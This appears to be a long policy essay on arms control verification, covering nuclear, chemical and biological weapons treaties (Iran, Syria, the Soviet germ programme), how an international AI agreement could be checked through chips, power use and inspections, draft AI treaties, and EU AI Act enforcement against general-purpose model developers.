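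Libya raised the subject of its weapons with American officials in 1999, when it was trying to escape sanctions over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. President Bush's supporters credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's later disarmament, though it may have hurried a deal that Gaddafi already wanted. His government had also made little progress with the centrifuges it had bought. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government described his disarmament as a mistake it would not repeat.

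South Africa built its six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them only in 1993. IAEA inspectors used the operating records of the enrichment plant to work out how much bomb material it should have made, and concluded that South Africa's declaration was consistent with those records. They needed the government's full cooperation to reconstruct that history. South Africa gave up its weapons mainly because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was preparing to give up power.

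### Iran up to 2018

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that it had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran was right about the rule, but inspectors then found that it had hidden enrichment work and small plutonium experiments for up to 18 years.

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment for a time. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran Watch reproduces an American statement listing six resolutions, the last from 2010. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

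Two changes then made a deal possible. In 2012 American banking sanctions and an EU ban on Iranian oil cut Iran's oil exports by about half, and the United States later accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, the level used in power reactors, and to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

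The Western governments worried that Russia or China would later veto new sanctions, so the diplomats arranged for the old UN sanctions to return without a new vote. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, those sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's main limits. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal, saying it ignored Iran's missiles and expired too soon, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Weapons usually need about 90%, but going from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the separation work needed to reach 60% from natural uranium.

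The 2015 deal with Iran is the best evidence that sanctions and inspections can restrain a government that wants to keep the option of a bomb. It held while the United States, which had pressed hardest for it, stayed in, which fits the view that rules depend on the leading powers. UN sanctions alone had changed little between 2006 and 2012.

### Iran since the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Under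 a new law, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

In August Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism from the 2015 deal. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Even if the resolution had received enough votes, a Western veto could have blocked it. The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, although Russia and China said the three European governments had no right to restore them. A legal mechanism can prevent a veto from blocking sanctions, but it cannot make a country that buys Iran's oil enforce them.

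The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had missed. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The vote came fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, whereas the same step took less than five months in 2005 and 2006.

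Russia and China voted against the referral and said it had no legal basis. Their opposition makes new penalties unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible", while President Masoud Pezeshkian offered inspections as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 15 November a deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war was definitively over.

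The United States and its European allies reply that there is no technical obstacle. They complained at the IAEA's board meeting that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA still does not know exactly where the enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 is, or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

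Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which would be enough for more than ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA thinks that over 200 kg of it is at one site, enough for nearly five bombs.

The attacks did cause a delay. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no effort to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But inspectors have lost track of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium, whose amount and location they knew before June 2025. Two nuclear-armed countries, one of them outside the NPT, attacked a member's safeguarded plants, so other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors doesn't protect them from attack. If Iraq after 1981 is a guide, the damage will matter less than what Iran's government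 decides next, and outsiders are now badly placed to find that out.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Four had them when he spoke. By 1975 there were probably seven: the five recognised powers, India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Today there are nine, with the addition of Pakistan and North Korea.

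The gap between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence for the NPT than it looks. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if arms control failed. Such forecasts also tended to count countries that could build a bomb, many of which never tried.

Alliances explain part of the difference. West Germany and Japan had dangerous neighbours and the industry to build nuclear weapons, but they also had American protection. Britain and France built their own bombs even though they were in NATO. Sweden belonged to no alliance but still gave up its nuclear weapons research in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its other forces and partly because its officers expected American help in a war.

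Cost is a weaker explanation. The technology was expensive for everyone in the 1940s, but Pakistan and North Korea later built bombs despite being poor. For most governments, the larger deterrent was how other countries might respond. Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly as a threat that keeps governments from starting weapons programmes. After American laws in the 1970s made the threat credible, he found, the countries that still started programmes were ones that depended little on the United States.

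Some countries gave up the bomb before joining the treaty. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and joined in 1995 and 1998. Australia's record better supports the case for the treaty. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the option of a bomb, so he signed the treaty reluctantly and did not ratify it. Gough Whitlam, a later prime minister, ratified it in 1973. After that, any government that wanted a bomb would have had to break the treaty or withdraw from it.

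The NPT probably did more to keep reluctant countries from seeking nuclear weapons than to stop determined ones. This is consistent with statistical studies, which find fewer weapons programmes among members but cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from members' existing lack of interest in weapons. The record could therefore worsen if countries become less secure. Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 and handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for security assurances from Russia and other countries, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

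### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without one, as the previous two had. Russia blocked the 2022 text over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it had seized from Ukraine, and the United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

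This time the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight over five versions. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its plants. Viet never put the text forward for adoption because he saw no consensus.

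The five recognised nuclear powers were quarrelling over much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The passages deleted or weakened included calls for a successor to New START, for promises not to use nuclear weapons first and for limits on modernising arsenals. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the same happened to the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Other members kept language supporting a complete ban on nuclear tests, despite American objections.

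The dispute is partly about what Article VI requires. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must negotiate in good faith on disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Russia and the United States point to the warheads they have scrapped since the Cold War. China, which is now building more, says the countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first, while the United States says China must join the talks. In 2017 frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it doesn't bind any of them.

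The failed conference didn't change any country's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. She also warned the five nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their promises if they neglected their own. The evidence for that warning is mixed. Complaints about Article VI are decades old, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, for reasons that had little to do with disarmament. The more immediate problem is that members can't agree on what to do about violations. The final draft left out North Korea's weapons programme entirely, apparently because Russia objected.

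### What scarce material made possible

Every known way to make a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs in nature in usable amounts. A government needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to produce plutonium, or a great many centrifuges to enrich uranium. These facilities take years to build, need parts that few companies make, and can leave traces in dust that inspectors detect. Outsiders therefore had time to act even when inspections failed. Iraq worked in secret for about a decade and Libya for longer, but neither got a bomb.

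Early warning did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Inspectors found the first clear evidence fourteen years before the first test, but no government was willing to do what stopping the programme required. The expected penalty in the earlier calculation depends on the chance that somebody acts on a discovery, and that chance was small until North Korea had a weapon.

Scarce material is easiest to control before it is made. Iran's enrichment plants were large and hard to move, but trucks could carry its 60% uranium in a few dozen canisters. Rules on such a technology work best when they limit production and leave a wide gap between ordinary use and a weapon, as the 3.67% ceiling on enrichment did.

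Other technologies share only some of these features. Very few factories make the advanced chips used to train AI models, and governments can count and track the chips, although they also have harmless uses. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit on compute would need frequent revision, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes little from year to year. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and a check of stocks and shipments would show nothing missing.

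## Can cheating be detected?

Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because it is scarce and hard to make. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to find. A pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve gas, and a laboratory can grow a large culture of anthrax from a single vial. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but only the chemical ban has an inspectorate.

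### Inspectors for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. About 500 people work for its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

A new party declares any chemical weapons it has and then destroys them while inspectors watch. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed its last sarin rockets in July 2023. Britain's ambassador, Joanna Roper, used her *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council* to welcome the end of all declared stockpiles.

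Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, about 240 in a normal year. The Convention groups chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so a country may keep only tiny amounts for research and protection. Factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics, so companies may produce it in bulk if they report it. Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and can take samples.

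If a party suspects a secret site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. It may also cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers.

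No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and a search that found nothing would help a guilty government look innocent. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. The power may still deter some cheating, but probably much less than it once did, because nobody has used it in 29 years.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW soon doubted that the declaration was complete, and after 11 years of questions, the OPCW (2024) reported that 19 issues were still open and involved significant amounts of weapons that Syria might not have declared. Syria's air force kept using sarin and chlorine after 2013, according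 to OPCW investigators, and the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new one let inspectors in. Britain's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* describes evidence of a nerve agent at a site that Assad's government had never declared. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared stock in August 2026. The newspaper's Arabic edition reports that the new government has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Inspectors had known for a decade that Syria's figures were inconsistent, but they could not find the weapons until the government changed.

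Russia's case exposed a different weakness. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury put Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain blames Russia for this attack and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020. Russia denies both.

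The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections are much better at finding the tonnes of nerve agent an army needs than the milligrams an assassin needs, which a small laboratory can make. The lists that guide routine inspections did not include Novichok agents until the parties added them after the Salisbury attack.

Detection is easier on the battlefield in Ukraine because soldiers can collect spent grenades and take samples. A Ukrainian report in November 2026 concluded that Russian forces were using riot control agents such as tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a weapon. OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methods met their standards, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain now wants the OPCW to name those responsible. Even if it does, a Russian veto would block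 any UN sanctions.

### No inspectors for germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has almost 190 parties. It bans germs and toxins for hostile use but allows research on vaccines and defences, so an inspector would often have to judge a scientist's purpose. The convention has no inspectors, and its permanent office has about four staff. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it for an investigation.

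The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

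In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts visited several of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts denied that the programme existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Two years later, American and Russian scientists showed that most victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant on the same day.

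The Soviet government hid its germ weapons programme for about 17 years after signing the ban. Regular inspections might have raised the alarm sooner. In Iraq, for example, UN inspectors found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria in laboratories, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making germ weapons, and more details emerged after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. But those inspectors had extraordinary powers because Iraq had lost a war.

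Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the Convention that would have provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that Washington would not accept the text even with changes. He said the visits would do little to catch cheats and could reveal the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against germ weapons. Supporters thought that imperfect visits were better than none. That September, *The New York Times* described secret American projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, which Washington said were defensive. The United States therefore had secrets to protect, but other governments also had reason to want a closer look at the projects.

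In 2022 the parties set up a working group to return to the subject. By late August 2026 they had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session runs from 7 to 11 December. The report would recommend two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. On verification, it mostly sets out what governments would discuss next.

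The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Some delegates wonder whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons, would be a better basis for investigations.

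Companies that make DNA to order could check for misuse without any inspectorate. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, reports that in 2006 a journalist had a piece of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. Some companies now screen orders voluntarily, but a customer can split a dangerous sequence between suppliers or make it on a benchtop machine. Berman wants large economies to require screening by any DNA supplier that sells in their markets. Screening could catch terrorists and careless buyers, but a government with its own laboratories would not need to order DNA.

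### The risk of letting inspectors in

Mahley objected that inspections proving compliance can also reveal secrets, and Moscow long refused to admit missile inspectors for a similar reason. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare.

Their mathematical model shows how much detection a deal needs. Suppose that a state which tries to arm in secret succeeds with probability λ in a given year, gains *G* if it succeeds and pays *k* for trying. The deal is worth *S* to it, and it loses *S* if it succeeds, because the new weapon becomes obvious, or if its rival detects a failed attempt, which happens with probability *t*. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the state keeps the deal if

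[λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If the state has a 20% chance of success, it keeps the deal as long as its rival would detect at least half of all failed attempts. If that chance rises to 30%, the rival must detect all of them. A technology that a country can develop quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

The deal must also be safe for the state that admits inspectors. Catching half of all attempts to cheat might require visits that reveal its air defences, and its rival might then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. In that case, the state will refuse those visits, and its rival will not accept weaker ones.

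Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq before the 2003 war. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals to allow inspections as evidence that he still had weapons.

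Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. The United States first proposed letting inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty on missiles go anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology. The two sides settled for more limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory's gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the designs of permitted ones.

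The table applies Coe and Vaynman's reasoning to the weapons discussed so far and to AI.

| Technology | Visible from outside? | What inspectors might expose | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, in shipyards | Weak defences | Limits without inspectors |
| Missile silos, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Missile designs | Limits without inspectors |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Not reliably | Other missiles | A ban with limited inspections |
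| Nuclear material, 1968 | Partly | Little, at civilian plants | Regular inspections |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly | Industrial and military secrets | Regular inspections, with limits on access |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | Drug research and biodefence | A ban without inspectors |
| Large AI training runs | The building, but not its use | Models, code and military work | No agreement yet |

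The theory fits the bans on chemical and biological weapons fairly well. Its weak point is the assumption that enough inspectors can always make detection nearly certain. That assumption is reasonable for missile factories, but no number of inspectors could find every vial stored in a freezer.

### Checking what AI chips do

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it runs through the whole economy. An AI treaty would face both problems. Inspectors would also have to look for evidence in the same buildings where developers keep their secrets. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have the model itself.

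*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed recent assessment. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Checking them means confirming that companies use their known data centres as declared and that nobody has a hidden one.

A treaty body could start by counting the most advanced chips. Only a few companies make them, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find in data centres. Governments already restrict exports, but no international register exists and smuggling is common. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, though the true number could have been far higher or lower.

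A hidden data centre would still use a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 of them busy for 100 days and draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a large town. Satellites and power records could reveal a site that size. But newer chips need less power for the same work, and a government could hide its chips among ordinary servers.

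Inspectors could visit data centres now if governments allowed it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often replace them. Relying on inspections makes a treaty possible sooner but exposes more secrets.

Companies could also declare their large training runs, as some laws already require. Checking the declarations is harder. A developer could record its code, data and intermediate results, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen segments on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the segments were false, rerunning 300 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But nobody has built such computers for a treaty, and a cheating developer could design data that pass the test.

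The developer could also leave a secret run out of its records, so inspectors would have to account for all the work the chips did. Power meters could help, but if inspectors can estimate the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s only to within 5%, their margin of error equals the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could do about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25.

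Baker and colleagues describe two other technical methods. Security features inside a chip could keep a protected log of its activity, and some chips already have simpler versions of these features. But China and the United States would each have to trust chips designed in the other country. Devices attached to the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work, and engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres. They conclude that a determined state could probably get around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

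Methods that rely on people, namely whistleblower protection, staff interviews and spying, are closer to ready. But they have limits. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and still kept its secret until Pasechnik defected.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If the three technical methods and the three that rely on people each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the three that rely on people would together catch 66% of violations and all six would catch 88%. In practice, failures would often be related, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence undermines both whistleblowing and interviews.

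### Cheaper training, released models and secret use

A limit on training compute weakens as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years after a treaty set a cap of 10^24 operations, a run at the cap would match one that needed 64 times as much compute when the cap was set. To prevent the same models from being trained, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.6 × 10^22, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

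Chip checks can't recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can download them, and removing a model's safeguards by further training takes far less compute than building it. A treaty could ban future releases, and inspectors could easily see whether a company had published a model, but they could not find the copies people had downloaded.

Governments could also use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. A model that helps plan a cyberattack can run on the same chips as a customer service chatbot. RAND's methods leave out small-scale use, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. The methods also would not show whether a human had approved a military strike, so they could not verify the promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

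A ban on using AI to make biological weapons has the same problem, on top of the lack of inspectors for such weapons. James Lewis, an American technology policy analyst, dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026). His dismissal goes too far if the agreement covers developers as well as users. Governments could require AI companies to test whether a model helps people make weapons, and evaluators inside the companies could confirm that the tests took place.

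The tests themselves are less reliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has said they cannot certify a system as safe. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology probably won't help a novice make a weapon, but one that can may not be much help in a laboratory either. Everyone bound by a treaty could therefore follow its testing rules without reducing the danger much.

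### Draft treaties

Several researchers have drafted treaties that depend on these checks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. Governments would report where they keep large numbers of chips, then negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the rules. They would review the cap at least once a year. The draft also bans possessing models above the cap. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the cap allows, so the parties would have to delete most of today's leading models and trust each other not to keep copies.

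*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, offers it as an illustration. The draft would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need about two years at full speed to do 10^24 operations. A hundred such groups working together perfectly could do it in about a week, so the draft also counts linked chips as one group. Countries outside the treaty could not have the chips at all, much as the Montreal Protocol cut off trade in CFCs.

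MIRI's draft lets the head of the new agency tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the agency's council would have to approve the change. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is harder to monitor than chips because researchers can work on ideas with a few ordinary computers. MIRI acknowledges that enforcement could become much harder if a new kind of AI needed fewer specialised chips.

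Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic treaty. Models above a compute threshold would need audits of their capabilities, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their plan would expose fewer secrets to foreign governments if each institute audited its own country's companies, but then rivals would have to trust each other's auditors.

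MIRI modelled much of its proposed agency on the OPCW, including challenge inspections. A majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve each inspection, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. The OPCW's rule favours inspectors even more, yet no government has requested a challenge inspection. An AI treaty could give each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year without requiring an accusation, as New START did for missile bases.

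## Can EU law bind AI companies based elsewhere?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to question and fine companies that build general-purpose AI models, and to test the models, whereas no AI treaty has inspectors yet. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, but EU law applies to them because they sell in Europe, whether or not their own governments agree. The Commission's influence over them therefore depends on how much they want European customers and how easily they can treat those customers differently from everyone else.

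### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe without a treaty. A company has to follow EU rules on what it sells in the EU. If making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, the company will follow the EU rules everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because their exporters already comply and want domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

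Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out when companies follow EU rules worldwide. The market has to be large enough that companies won't give it up. The rules have to be stricter than other countries', because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the rest. The regulator needs the staff and legal powers to make companies obey, and the product has to be costly to make in several versions. Bradford adds that rules on consumer goods work better than rules on capital, because a bank can move a trading desk out of Frankfurt to avoid EU rules, while a company has to follow them to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers.

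Apple's iPhone shows how much the cost of making separate versions affects whether a company applies EU rules worldwide. An EU law required new phones to have a USB-C charging socket by the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones worldwide in 2023. Another made it allow rival app stores from March 2024, and it did so only in the EU. Making two kinds of socket would have complicated manufacturing, but software can check which country a user is in.

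Suppose a company earns 100 a year in Europe. Meeting an EU rule costs it 20, running a separate European version costs another 30, and applying the rule everywhere would lose it 10 in other markets. One worldwide version then costs 30, two versions cost 50 and leaving Europe costs 100, so the company applies the rule everywhere. If a separate version adds only 2, the company follows the rule only in Europe. If it earns only 15 in Europe, it leaves. It might also stay and break the rule if the expected fine is lower than the cost of all three options.

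EU rules on training data, safety testing and security are likely to change AI products worldwide, because training a frontier model twice would be enormously expensive and a company can't protect a model's weights from theft for its European customers alone. Other rules may change products only in Europe, because companies can easily label AI-generated images or refuse to answer certain questions in some countries and not others. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, Elon Musk's social network X said it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

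### What developers must do

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many operations in three days.

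The developer has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. A developer based outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it.

Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below that level, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

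These developers must attack their own models to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Publishing a model's weights under an open licence exempts a developer from some paperwork but not from these duties, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

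Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral as signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

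### From a question to a recall

The Commission starts by requesting information from the developer, sometimes after informal talks. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The developer must reply, and if the reply isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then allows the Commission to tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

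Article 101 caps the fine for a deliberate or negligent breach at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so one with turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million. The 7% maximum cited in some news reports applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. The Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

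Losing the EU market would usually cost a company more than a fine. If a company with sales of €30 billion made a sixth of them in the EU, a recall of its model would cost it €5 billion of revenue a year. European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it too, so the threat of a recall is most believable when the model has close substitutes.

### The first four months

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a post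 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

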